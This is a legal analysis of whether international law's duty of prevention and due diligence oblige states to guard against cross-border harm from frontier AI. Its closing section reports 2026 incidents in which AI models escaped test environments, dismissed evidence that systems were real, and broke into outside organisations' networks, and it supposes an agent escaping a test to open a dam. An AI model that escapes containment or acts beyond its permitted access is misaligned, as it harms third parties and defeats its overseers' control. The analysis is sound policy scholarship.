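The statement that states must take appropriate measures against serious cross-border harm from AI can be defended as existing law, on the ground that states already have a general duty to prevent serious harm to one another and the statement only names one source of harm. It leaves the choice of measures to each government, so a lawyer can deduce it from the general duty within the limits that the Commission allows. The objection is that the practice behind the general duty concerns physical dangers such as polluted rivers and factory fumes. If the duty does not cover harm done through computer networks, the words "from AI" extend it and so make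 new law. The case for existing law is therefore strongest where AI contributes to physical damage across a border, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen. The Commission's new project on due diligence may clarify what level of care the general duty requires.

A lawyer could defend the rule "states must assess frontier models before release" as existing law by arguing that no government can take reasonable care over a risk it has never examined. States must also assess some industrial projects that may damage a neighbour's environment. The words "frontier models" and "before release" are harder to defend. A rule could just as well require an assessment before training, or before a company starts to use a model internally, and state practice has not settled on any of these times. An honest commentary would separate these details from the general duty to examine serious cross-border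 risks in advance. It might present that duty as existing law, if the evidence supports that, and the choice of models and timing as a proposal.

The best argument that existing law requires states to license AI training above a fixed amount of computation starts from the permits governments commonly require for dangerous activities, such as running a nuclear plant. If reasonable care includes requiring prior permission for those activities, it could include requiring permission to train a dangerous model. But this argument supports a permit based on danger, not on a specific amount of computation. Custom can contain numbers, such as the 200-mile limit of the exclusive economic zone, but that limit became custom only because coastal states claimed it and others accepted it. Governments would have to accept a common computation threshold in the same way.

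Without such practice, the licensing sentence is *lex ferenda*, a proposal for new law. A treaty could set the figure for its parties, and the figure might later become custom if other states adopted the same limit because they believed the law required them to. Even then, it might not stay useful for long, because better training methods can produce an equally dangerous model with less computation, while a customary threshold would change only as fast as state practice.

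## The duty to prevent serious harm to other states

The duty to prevent serious harm abroad has older and better support than the other six candidates. Governments and courts applied versions of it to warships, factory fumes and naval mines long before language models existed. It does not depend on a particular technology, so a lawyer can invoke it without first finding state practice on AI. The difficulty is that almost every decision behind it concerned physical damage.

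### From a warship to the climate

One of the earliest cases involved a dangerous product from a private company. During the American Civil War, a shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy. The American minister in London warned the British government, which was officially neutral but acted too late to stop the ship from leaving in 1862. The *Alabama* captured or destroyed dozens of American merchant ships. In the 1871 Treaty of Washington, the two countries agreed on "due diligence" as the standard for judging Britain's conduct. The next year, a tribunal ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by this ship and others.

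*Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025) finds that arbitrators in this period commonly applied due diligence where events under one state's control affected the rights of another. Penelope Ridings leads the International Law Commission's work on the subject. The *Alabama* award is weak evidence of custom on its own, however, because Britain stated in the treaty that it did not accept the agreed rules as law in force in 1862.

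In the 1928 Island of Palmas case, the arbitrator Max Huber reasoned that a state's exclusive right to govern its territory carries a duty to protect the rights of other states there. He made this remark in passing, since the United States and the Netherlands were disputing who owned the island and neither had complained of cross-border harm, but later lawyers built on it.

*Trail Smelter* applied the idea to pollution. Sulphur dioxide from a smelter in British Columbia damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 a tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. Canada was therefore responsible for harm caused by a private company, and the tribunal imposed detailed controls on the smelter. But Canada had already agreed by treaty to arbitrate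 the matter, and the tribunal relied heavily on US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states.

The International Court of Justice gave the duty its best-known wording in 1949, in *Corfu Channel*. Two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors had died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The Court still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them, and it warned nobody. The Court held that every state has a duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". This wording covers more than pollution, so it is useful for AI. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a shared river, the Court cited it as a basis for the customary duty to prevent significant environmental damage.

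The International Law Commission set out this duty in most detail in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Article 3 requires the state where such an activity occurs to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across the border, or at least to minimise the risk. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as a duty to make the best possible effort, not to guarantee that no harm occurs. The articles never became a treaty. The general duty in Article 3 reflects custom, but some of the detailed procedures in later articles have weaker support as custom.

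In a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that custom requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system, under a "stringent" standard of due diligence. As Ridings recounts, a state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit private companies' emissions. She also found that the opinion aligned fairly closely with many governments' written statements to the Court, which strengthens the opinion as evidence of custom. A state in breach must stop the conduct, make reparation and guarantee that it will not repeat the conduct, as Climate Rights International (2026) notes. A UN resolution affirmed the opinion in May 2026.

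The opinion helps the case for AI duties because the Court applied an old rule to a danger very different from the one in *Trail Smelter*, with many private sources and harm that does not cross a single border. That help is limited because the Court was still dealing with environmental harm.

### The no-harm rule, the duty of prevention and due diligence

Courts and governments have often used "no-harm rule", "duty of prevention" and "due diligence" interchangeably. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, suggested a clearer way to distinguish them. In this scheme, the no-harm rule is the broad foundation, under which a state must not allow harmful activities within its jurisdiction or control. The duty of prevention develops that rule for environmental law and requires states to act in advance against a risk of significant harm. Due diligence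 is the standard for judging whether a state did enough.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in one country and opens the gates of a dam in another, flooding a valley. The no-harm rule makes the flood a legal matter between the two states. Under the duty of prevention, the first state had to act before the flood if there was a significant risk of such an event. If it took every reasonable step, it met the standard of due diligence and broke no rule, despite the flood.

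If due diligence is only a standard, it cannot create an obligation by itself, and a lawyer must attach it to another duty. According to Ridings, most scholars had come to see it as only a standard by the early 2000s. But some governments treat the *Corfu Channel* wording as a duty in its own right, particularly when they explain how international law applies in cyberspace. Oyarzábal reports that several states in the climate proceedings argued that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm and has no minimum threshold of significance.

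The climate opinion did not settle this disagreement. Ridings (2026) asked in a Cambridge lecture, *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, whether the Court had allowed for a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states. Such a duty would plainly cover frontier AI. Until a court or many governments confirm that it exists, a careful lawyer would rely on the narrower authorities and test each of their elements.

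### Control over the source

A state's duty covers only harm it has the power to prevent. The United States and China have that power over developers whose offices, staff and data centres are on their territory. They can pass statutes, inspect buildings and order a company to stop. A company's independence from the state is no defence, as Canada's liability for the smelter shows.

It is harder to tell which state has control when a company based in one state trains its model in another. The 2001 articles place the duty on the state that has the activity on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. Both states could therefore have a duty, each for what it can influence. The state hosting the data centre can cut its power, while the company's home state can usually act against the company's managers and assets.

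A government's ability to prevent harm also depends on how a company releases its model. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can block a dangerous user, and the government can order it to do so. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy the model and run it elsewhere, and neither the company nor its government can recall the copies. The government can therefore prevent harm from such models mostly by acting before publication.

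Oyarzábal doubts that a strictly territorial idea of due diligence suits problems as diffuse as those of cyberspace. He notes that the Institut de Droit International, a private association of international lawyers, discussed due diligence and sovereignty in 2025 without referring to territory or boundaries. Whether due diligence is strictly territorial makes little difference to a host state before release, since the developer is on its territory and under its control, but it could matter a good deal for copies of a model running in a third country.

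### What a government knows or ought to know

In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice refused to presume that a state knows about everything that happens on its territory. But it let Britain prove Albania's knowledge from circumstantial evidence, because a victim cannot freely collect evidence in territory that another state controls. A state injured by an American or Chinese model would have the same difficulty finding out what that country's regulators knew.

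The duty to prevent harm can arise even when a state does not actually know of the risk. In the Srebrenica case, the Court held that the treaty duty to prevent genocide arises once a state learns of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it. The Commission's commentary on the 2001 articles uses a similar test, based on the possible harm that a properly informed observer saw or ought to have seen. Oyarzábal connects this test to the vigilance expected of a good government. He adds that a state is expected to know more as technology improves.

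It is now easy to prove that governments know about the dangers of frontier AI in general. In 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned of loss of control, including local failures that could spread across borders. After this warning, no government can credibly argue that a serious cross-border accident with an AI agent was unforeseeable.

Judges might use such findings as the Court did in its climate opinion, when it treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science on the causes and effects of climate change. The AI panel has a much shorter record and did not predict a severe loss of control. Its work so far proves that the danger is foreseeable, but not that it is probable.

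It is harder to show that a state knew of a particular danger. A ministry cannot learn from a general warning that a certain model can help design a virus, and the developer may have found this out in its own tests without telling anyone. But the 2001 commentary extends the duty of prevention to identifying activities that carry a significant risk. A government that never set up any way to find out would therefore have trouble pleading ignorance, although this does not mean that custom requires a particular test.

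Host governments would probably prefer a narrower standard. UNIDIR reports that in 2021 a UN expert group on cyberspace, whose norms are voluntary, referred to a state that is aware of a wrongful act or has been notified of it in good faith. A standard based on awareness or notice works for an attack already under way, but it would do much less to make governments look for dangerous capabilities before a release.

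### How likely and how serious the harm must be

The duty of prevention covers significant harm, which the 2001 commentary describes as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. An epidemic or a long power failure easily meets this threshold. The probability of harm is harder to assess, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often frontier AI will cause disasters.

Article 2 of the 2001 articles defines risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. A meltdown at a nuclear power station, for example, is unlikely in any given year, but the state must still guard against it. The Institut de Droit International (2025) adopted almost the same definition for the environment beyond national jurisdiction, and included long-term effects. The Institut does not represent governments, so this is evidence of expert opinion, not state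 practice. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice also considered both how probable or foreseeable harm is and how severe it would be.

No text sets a minimum probability of harm for the duty to apply. Suppose government experts estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that releasing a model will lead to an epidemic that kills 10 million people abroad. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths. The same chance of an hour-long blackout would hardly count as a legal risk. The law does not require states to calculate expected tolls, but the example shows why a small probability can matter when the possible harm is very large.

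Experts still disagree about how much AI adds to the danger of biological weapons. This disagreement does not by itself take frontier models outside the duty, because the definition covers unlikely disasters. But a bare possibility of harm is not enough, and there must be some evidence of how the harm could happen. How far states must act on incomplete evidence depends partly on the separate idea of precaution.

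### Appropriate measures and national capacity

A state must do what is reasonable in its circumstances. It must adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly. Ridings lists the factors the Court used in the climate opinion, including scientific and technological information, relevant international rules and standards, and the state's capabilities. The assessment is objective, so a government's sincere belief that it did enough does not settle whether the state complied.

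After the UN panel's findings, a host government would struggle to show due diligence if it had no legal power to stop a dangerous release, no staff who could understand a test result and no means of learning about accidents. A government with competent inspectors and real penalties would probably meet the standard even if a disaster happened. Reliance on companies' voluntary promises is harder to judge, because states may choose their own methods, but a state shows little vigilance if nobody checks that the promises are kept.

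According to the 2001 commentary, states must take more care as the danger increases, and extremely hazardous activities require much stricter policies and enforcement. This would support supervising the most capable models closely and the rest more lightly. The word "stringent" in the climate opinion adds less than it seems to because, as Ridings notes, the Court did not explain what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one.

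International standards can influence what counts as reasonable even if they are not binding. If most governments with AI industries agreed at a summit that developers should protect model weights from theft, a state that ignored the problem would find its conduct harder to defend. The legal duty would still be the general duty of prevention, and the summit text would only help show what a careful government does.

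What the duty requires of a state depends on its capacity. A poor country that hosts one foreign-owned data centre cannot employ hundreds of AI specialists, and the law does not require it to. Oyarzábal thinks that international cooperation should help states that cannot meet the standard alone. The United States and China, which have most of the world's advanced computing power, could not claim to lack capacity. China's general status as a developing country would help it little, because the relevant capacity is its ability to supervise AI. Nor would it help either government much to say that companies have hired most of the people who understand the technology, because a wealthy state can pay for expertise or require companies to provide it.

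### Whether the duty stops at physical harm

A host government's best defence is that these rules were never meant for software. Article 1 of the 2001 articles covers only activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission included these words mainly to exclude economic policy, such as an interest rate decision that damages a neighbour's exports. But under its commentary, the activity itself must also have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality.

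In the commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk that the stored explosives will blow up by accident, but not the risk that somebody will use the weapons in a war, because that risk does not arise from the physical nature of the storage.

This example makes it hard to apply the 2001 articles to AI. If a criminal uses a model to make a pathogen, the deaths are physical, but a person has deliberately turned information into a weapon. That looks more like using the stored weapons than an explosion in the depot. An AI agent that opens a dam's gates without anyone intending it is closer to the accidental explosion. Even then, a lawyer would have to argue that an instruction sent through a network is physical enough for the articles to apply. If the only damage is stolen or corrupted data, the articles give almost no support for a duty to prevent it.

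Supporters of an AI duty can answer that the articles do not mark the limits of custom. The Commission chose their scope partly to keep its project manageable, and several older decisions involve deliberate wrongs by other people and do not limit a government's duty to industrial accidents. Unknown persons laid the mines in the Corfu Channel, and the crew of the *Alabama* chose to attack merchant ships. In the Tehran hostages case of 1980, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect the American embassy from militants.

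This answer is persuasive, but in each of those cases the government knew or must have known about a specific danger: a minefield, a threatened embassy or a ship under construction. A lawyer who relies on *Corfu Channel* to avoid the 2001 articles' physical test may therefore lose the benefit of their broad definition of risk. General warnings about frontier AI would probably not be enough. If a foreign government had given the host state evidence that a named group was using a model on servers there to design a pathogen, and the host state had done nothing, the claim would be much stronger and the host state would have very little defence.

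Oyarzábal also cautions against using environmental law as a template for other fields, because some of its elements may be too specific to it. The duty to make reasonable efforts and the need for some knowledge of the danger have a long history outside environmental law. The formula about unlikely disasters has less support outside that field, so that part of the AI argument most needs confirmation from governments.

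### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Lawyers make a similar argument about solar geoengineering, which aims to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. No treaty in force deals specifically with this technique, and states have almost no practice of regulating such projects. But the particles would spread around the world and might change the rainfall that farmers in other countries depend on. The lawyers argue that the duty of prevention therefore already requires a state to control any large project on its territory.

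The International Law Commission's 2021 guidelines on protecting the atmosphere give the argument some support. They recommend prudence and caution in large-scale, intentional modification of the atmosphere, "subject to any applicable rules of international law". The recommendation uses "should", but the reference to applicable rules implies that existing law may govern such modification.

Private companies can start solar geoengineering or frontier AI development before governments have agreed on rules. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico, and a few months later the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such experiments. A few balloons could not significantly affect the climate, so the duty of prevention hardly applied to them, but it would apply to a fleet of aircraft spraying sulphur dioxide for years. Similarly,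 a student's small language model creates no significant risk abroad, while a frontier model may.

The argument is stronger for geoengineering because the particles themselves would change the weather, without any misuse by criminals. Geoengineering fits the 2001 articles fairly well. The comparison shows that a new technology such as AI can fall under the old duty before any practice specific to it exists, but it does not remove the objection about physical consequences. The duty also does not ban geoengineering outright, and a state that studied the risks and took proper care might lawfully proceed. Advocates of a complete halt to frontier AI training would therefore need a different rule.

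### The International Law Commission's work on due diligence

The International Law Commission may eventually clarify how far these duties reach. Ridings proposed due diligence as a topic in *La diligence due en droit international* (2024), which traces the concept to the idea that states must prevent uses of their territory that damage the rights and interests of others. The Commission took up the topic on 30 May 2025 and appointed Ridings special rapporteur (International Law Commission, *Due diligence in international law*, 2026).

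Ridings's first report, A/CN.4/792 of 4 March 2026, surveys material since the late nineteenth century and identifies questions for later work. According to UNIDIR, it acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear. Ridings proposes to look for elements common to general international law and special fields, possibly including information technology. A finding that the same elements apply in cyberspace would support the argument that due diligence applies to AI, though it would not settle which models a government must examine.

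The International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026) Daily Bulletin* (2026) shows that members debated the report from 30 June to 6 July 2026, and Ridings summed up the next day. Oyarzábal urged her to compare different fields and regions before generalising from environmental law. He had reason for concern, since a study group of the International Law Association, a private body, had abandoned the same subject because it could not find a workable method. He also wanted the next report to be more prescriptive, and asked for a closer look at how states' duties relate to rules for private companies. He agreed with Ridings that it was too early to decide whether due diligence is an obligation in its own right.

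Governments reacted to the choice of topic before they saw the report. The Nordic Countries welcomed the choice in October 2025, and *Statement on behalf of the European Union and its Member States* (Kraemer and Hoffmeister, 2025) referred to a stringent standard of due diligence in connection with sea-level rise. Neither reaction shows that these governments accept a duty concerning AI, because a government can welcome a study without knowing its conclusions, and sea-level rise is an environmental problem.

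The General Assembly's legal committee took up the Commission's work on 26 October 2026 and met again over the next two days, according to the UN Sixth Committee. Ridings reports on her website's *International Law Commission* page that states have been asked for examples of their practice to assist her second report. A government that supervises AI developers because it believes it owes this to other countries could say so in its reply, which would be evidence of acceptance as law.

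### Who may complain of a breach

The state that suffers the damage has the clearest claim. If attackers use a model from one country to shut down hospitals in another, the injured state can demand that the model's host state end its breach and make reparation. It must show that the host state failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the damage. The contribution may be hard to prove if the attackers could have used a similar model from elsewhere.

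It is less clear whether a state must wait for damage to occur before it can complain. Under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event happens, and the International Court of Justice applied this rule to genocide in the Srebrenica case. The climate opinion suggests that a breach can occur earlier. In Ridings's account, a state commits a wrongful act when it fails to exercise due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm. On that reasoning, a neighbouring state could complain about a wholly unsupervised developer before an accident. But significant harm to the climate had already occurred by 2025, so the opinion is an imperfect precedent for a disaster that has not happened.

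Uninjured states can complain of a breach only if the duty is owed to all, or *erga omnes*. The Institut de Droit International defines such duties as obligations under general international law towards the international community as a whole. The International Court of Justice introduced the idea in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), and its examples included the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. Under Article 48 of the Articles on State Responsibility, an uninjured state may demand that the breach stop and that the responsible state compensate the victims, but it cannot claim damages for itself.

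*Statement on the First Report on Compensation for the Damage Caused* (Oyarzábal, 2026) cites two later cases brought by states that had not been specially injured. Belgium sued Senegal for failing to prosecute a former president of Chad for torture, and The Gambia sued Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya. The Court allowed both states to bring claims, but each relied on a treaty that it and the state it sued had joined. These cases therefore do not prove that any state could sue over an unwritten duty concerning AI.

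The climate opinion is more helpful. The Court held that the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate is owed to all states, because they have a common interest in shared parts of the environment such as the atmosphere and the high seas. An AI-enabled attack on one country's hospitals does not obviously affect a comparable common interest. A loss of control that could spread worldwide, or an engineered pandemic, comes much closer to doing so. No court has yet extended the reasoning to such dangers, and the opinion does not require courts to do so.

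On 30 July 2026, the International Law Commission began a project on how to identify obligations owed to all and what follows from breaching them. The Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026) names Masahiko Asada as special rapporteur. The project could help determine whether a duty to prevent worldwide harm is owed to all because of the scale of the danger, or only if the danger affects a shared resource.

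Even a favourable answer would not let every state sue the United States or China. In its 1995 East Timor judgment, the Court held that it needs the defendant's consent to its jurisdiction even when the duty at issue is owed to all. The General Assembly could instead ask for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change in 2023 after a campaign led by Vanuatu. This would need a majority vote but not the consent of either host state.

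## Whether the duty of prevention covers digital harm

Nearly all the decisions behind the duty of prevention concerned physical damage, but an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may damage only data. Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether the duty also applies to harmful computer activity on a state's territory. They had hackers in mind rather than AI models, but if the duty does not cover hackers, it is unlikely to cover AI agents that do the same things.

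### A voluntary norm in the UN reports

Two kinds of UN body produced the main texts. The Groups of Governmental Experts had limited membership. The most recent had 25 states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. The open-ended working groups were open to every state. Both adopted their reports by consensus, so a single government could keep a sentence out by refusing to accept it.

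In 2013 the experts agreed that international law applies to states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs). According to *International Law*, a 2026 chapter by Andrea Gronke and Dominique Steinbrecher for UNIDIR, they also recorded certain expectations about due diligence. The next group agreed more specifically, in its 2015 report, that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts involving ICTs. The report lists this as one of eleven voluntary, non-binding norms and covers international law in a separate part.

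The 2021 expert report added that a state with knowledge or notice of such an act should take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address the problem. UNIDIR points out that this does not amount to a duty to monitor all ICT activity in the country. The first open-ended working group, which also finished in 2021, could not agree even on this limited expectation. Kenny (2023) reports in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law* that an early draft mentioned due diligence, but that the reference ended up in a chair's summary of disputed points.

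A second working group finished in July 2025. In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states repeated the 2015 sentence as a norm and separately listed "State responsibility and due diligence" among legal topics for further discussion. They also noted that large language models had lowered the barriers to malicious ICT activity and stressed the need to keep AI systems safe and secure, but attached no legal duty to either point.

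According to IISD, the 2025 report also established a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. It began work in 2026. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that states agreed to continue the legal discussion there. Gronke and Steinbrecher describe one group of states, including China, Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and Russia, that wants a new treaty to fill gaps in the law. Others, including Australia, Japan and the Nordic countries, think that existing law is enough and that governments only need to work out how it applies.

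Governments had several reasons to keep due diligence voluntary. Israel warned against carrying rules from one field into another, and said that national computer emergency teams already cooperate well without a legal duty. An attack may also pass through a dozen countries whose governments know nothing about it. Some governments run cyber operations themselves, and Michael Schmitt, who directed an influential expert manual on the subject, wrote in 2015 that states were conflicted because a binding duty would restrict their own operations as well as everyone else's.

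In the 2025 report, states reaffirmed that norms do not replace or alter their obligations under international law. A voluntary norm may therefore have much the same content as a legal duty. The label "voluntary" is good evidence that governments have not agreed on a special rule for cyberspace, but weaker evidence that no older duty applies there.

The norm is also a poor fit for AI accidents. It concerns internationally wrongful acts, which private companies do not normally commit. If a company's model damages a foreign network by mistake, the company's government could comply with the norm without taking any action against the company.

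### Which governments accept a binding duty

Kenny sorted the positions that governments had published by 2023. The table follows his classification.

| View of a binding due diligence duty in cyberspace | States |
|---|---|
| Support it | Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Deny or doubt it | Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |
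| Use language that also fits a voluntary norm | Australia, Canada, China, Poland |
| Want more clarity first | Singapore |
| Question whether existing law extends to cyberspace automatically, and want a treaty | Russia |

The 14 supporters hold different views of the duty. Denmark expects it to take shape over time, Japan says that its outer limit is unclear, and the Netherlands admits that not every country accepts it as an obligation in its own right. They also differ on how much a state must know and how serious the harm must be.

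Argentina, by contrast, denies that the duty exists. The United States says it has not identified the practice and acceptance as law that would support a general obligation of due diligence. Britain reads the fact that states call the norm "non-binding" as a sign that there is not enough practice for a specific rule. New Zealand is "not yet convinced" that the duty exists, and adds that any duty should apply only to a state that actually knows of the malicious activity, not to one that merely ought to have known.

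China's position is harder to classify than the table suggests. Its 2021 paper on sovereignty in cyberspace declares that "[n]o State shall knowingly allow its territory" to be used for ICT activities that undermine national security or interests. The word "shall" does not prove a legal duty, but the paper is about sovereignty, which China certainly regards as law. A state injured by an AI system from China could cite the sentence against China.

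After Kenny wrote, the African Union adopted a position for its 55 members in January 2024, and the European Union published a declaration later that year. Both treat due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation, so support is no longer mainly European. But an organisation's position is less clear evidence of what each member believes than the member's own statement, and most of the UN's 193 members have published no national position. By Gronke and Steinbrecher's count, only 81 states spoke about international law at the busiest of the second working group's eleven sessions.

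These positions would not support a new rule specific to cyberspace. The United States, the main host state, rejects such a rule, and several other states with strong cyber capabilities doubt it. The better argument for AI safety is that no new rule is necessary.

### The argument that older duties already apply

Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, make that argument. They think the debate has gone wrong by asking whether states have agreed on a rule called due diligence, and ask instead which duties states already have to protect others from harm online. Their case has three steps:

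1. Due diligence is a standard of conduct that belongs to many different duties and varies between them. A lawyer can therefore apply one of those duties to cyberspace without proving a separate rule of "cyber due diligence".
2. All of international law applies to cyberspace by default, unless a special rule says otherwise.
3. Four sets of duties already require care. Two are general: the *Corfu Channel* duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used against other states' rights, and the duty to prevent significant harm across borders. The other two come from human rights law and the law of armed conflict.

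If all three are right, states must already make their best efforts to prevent, halt and redress a range of online harms. This conclusion also depends on there being no special rule that exempts cyberspace from these duties. The UN norm can hardly be such a rule, since states agreed that it leaves their legal obligations unchanged.

The duty to prevent significant harm also covers lawful activities, so it could apply when an AI company tests a model legally but carelessly.

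Coco and de Souza Dias take a more modest approach than the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which Schmitt directed for a NATO-affiliated research centre. The *Manual* asserts a general principle of due diligence and derives a rule for cyberspace from it. Coco and de Souza Dias answer "Perhaps" when they ask whether such a principle exists, and their argument does not depend on it.

Some of their evidence is thin. They cite a 2020 statement in which EU members called on every country to exercise due diligence against malicious cyber operations during the pandemic. As Kenny notes, the EU members asked for action "consistent with international law" but did not say that the law required it. They also mention more than 130 scholars and practitioners who accepted a duty to protect the health sector from such operations, but these signatures are not state practice.

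### The reply that practice is missing

In his reply in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, Kenny accepts the first step but objects that Coco and de Souza Dias make the underlying duties far too wide.

In *Corfu Channel*, the Court based Albania's duty to give warning on three principles, and it listed the one about the use of territory separately from the freedom of maritime communication. Kenny therefore reads the judgment too narrowly when he treats it as a case about shipping, in which Albania's duty arose from the British ships' right of passage. His argument is stronger for the duty to prevent significant harm, because courts have confirmed that duty almost entirely in environmental cases. The Srebrenica judgment also supports him, because the Court said that duties to prevent differ from one instrument to another and declined to set out a general doctrine.

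Kenny's best argument is against the second step. If a general duty to prevent harm abroad applied by default to every activity, it would already cover a government that let its banks collapse and set off a worldwide financial crisis. Yet states have only non-binding standards for preventing such crises. They are also still negotiating a treaty on business and human rights, which such a duty would make partly redundant.

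The older duties of prevention arguably have limits, such as the need for significant harm. But the International Law Commission kept economic policy out of its 2001 articles by requiring physical consequences. If that requirement were dropped to cover digital harm, another rule would be needed to exclude economic policy, and governments have not agreed on one.

Kenny found no case of a government acting against a harmful cyber operation on its territory because it believed international law required it to. Governments do help each other with such incidents, but Israel describes this help as voluntary. If the duty needs its own state practice in cyberspace, this lack of practice is close to decisive against applying it to digital harm.

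Kenny also relies on the cyber operations that states such as the United States, Britain and Australia openly conduct abroad. He points out that France and the Netherlands conduct such operations too, although both support a binding duty. This evidence is weaker, because what a government's own agencies do abroad shows little about whether it must restrain private hackers at home.

He also has a practical worry that governments would use a broad duty to prevent online harm as an excuse for surveillance and censorship. That is a good reason not to make states monitor all internet traffic. The worry matters less for frontier AI, because a government can supervise a few large developers without reading anyone's email.

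Kenny allows that the growing number of supportive statements may be the early stages of a new rule. The positions of the African Union and the EU strengthen that possibility, and the Court's 2025 climate opinion does so indirectly.

The two sides disagree most about harm that stays inside computers. If an AI agent opens a dam in another country and people drown, the harm is the same as if someone had opened it by hand, and it is difficult to see why the duty of prevention should need a special rule to cover it. Coco and de Souza Dias have the stronger argument in that case. If the agent only copies a company's files, neither the older cases nor recent practice clearly supports a duty to prevent it, so Kenny's view is the safer statement of the law for now.

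### Applying the duty to AI agents

Talita Dias, the second of the two scholars, has since extended the argument to AI agents, which can act online without continuous human supervision. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, she writes that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow people to develop and deploy agents on their territory. The duty she describes protects companies and individuals abroad as well as other governments. It also covers malfunctions as well as misuse so, unlike the UN norm, it would apply to an agent that wrecks a foreign network by mistake.

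Dias wants governments and companies to test agents before and after deployment, detect failures, limit what agents can do and keep people in charge of high-stakes decisions. She presents these measures as ways to apply existing law and norms. They may help a court decide what a careful government would have done, but custom does not necessarily require each of them.

"Arguably" is the right word for two reasons. First, a new kind of software does not resolve the dispute with Kenny. Second, as Dias herself points out, states usually answer for foreseeable harm, and an agent may do something that nobody predicted. This second problem is real but easy to exaggerate. A government has to foresee the kind of harm that badly contained agents cause, and it can do that without predicting each step an agent will take, just as a keeper can know that a tiger needs a fence without predicting whom it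 will attack.

Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance*, which summarises a longer paper from the organisation where Dias works, makes a stronger claim. It lists preventing cross-border harm among the things governments "must" do when they use or regulate agents. That is defensible for physical harm, but the evidence does not yet support it for purely digital harm.

### The 2026 testing incidents

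In 2026, AI models being tested at several American companies entered the systems of outside organisations. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its infrastructure (Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken in after escaping from an isolated test environment.

Anthropic then searched its records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Meta also had an incident, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, links all three companies' incidents to one contractor. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered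 three companies' systems.

In the Anthropic cases, the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. Its September assessment was harsher, concluding that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

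According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. This incident raises a different legal question because the institute is a government body. Its conduct is attributable to Britain, so an injured state would not have to show that Britain failed to supervise someone else.

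All four companies are headquartered in the United States. Suppose that one of the victims was a Norwegian company and that Norway complained to Washington. The foreign victim is an assumption, since Anthropic has not named the organisations or their countries, and Hugging Face is based in New York.

Norway would claim that the American government failed to act. *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) argues that attributing such a failure to a state is much more straightforward than governments seem to realise. It would not matter that nobody at OpenAI meant to cause harm, although the main US computer crime statute requires intent, as Mondaq notes.

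Norway would first have difficulty proving what the American government knew. No published account shows that American officials knew of an unsafe test before July. Anthropic discovered the open connections only on 23 July, and the two victims it reached had noticed nothing. Norway's claim would therefore fail under New Zealand's test, which requires actual knowledge.

The claim would be stronger if the legal standard is what a state ought to have known. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it an open secret among AI developers that they had long expected an incident like the one at Hugging Face. There were public signs too. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) recounts that in April Anthropic had declined to make a model generally available because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. But a government does not necessarily know what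 its developers expect, and none of these signs pointed to a particular test.

The government could have acted. Earlier in the year it had cited national security to block new models from OpenAI and Anthropic until it was satisfied they were safe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. It had also used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, which in practice disabled them for all customers, as Csernatoni and Pawlak report.

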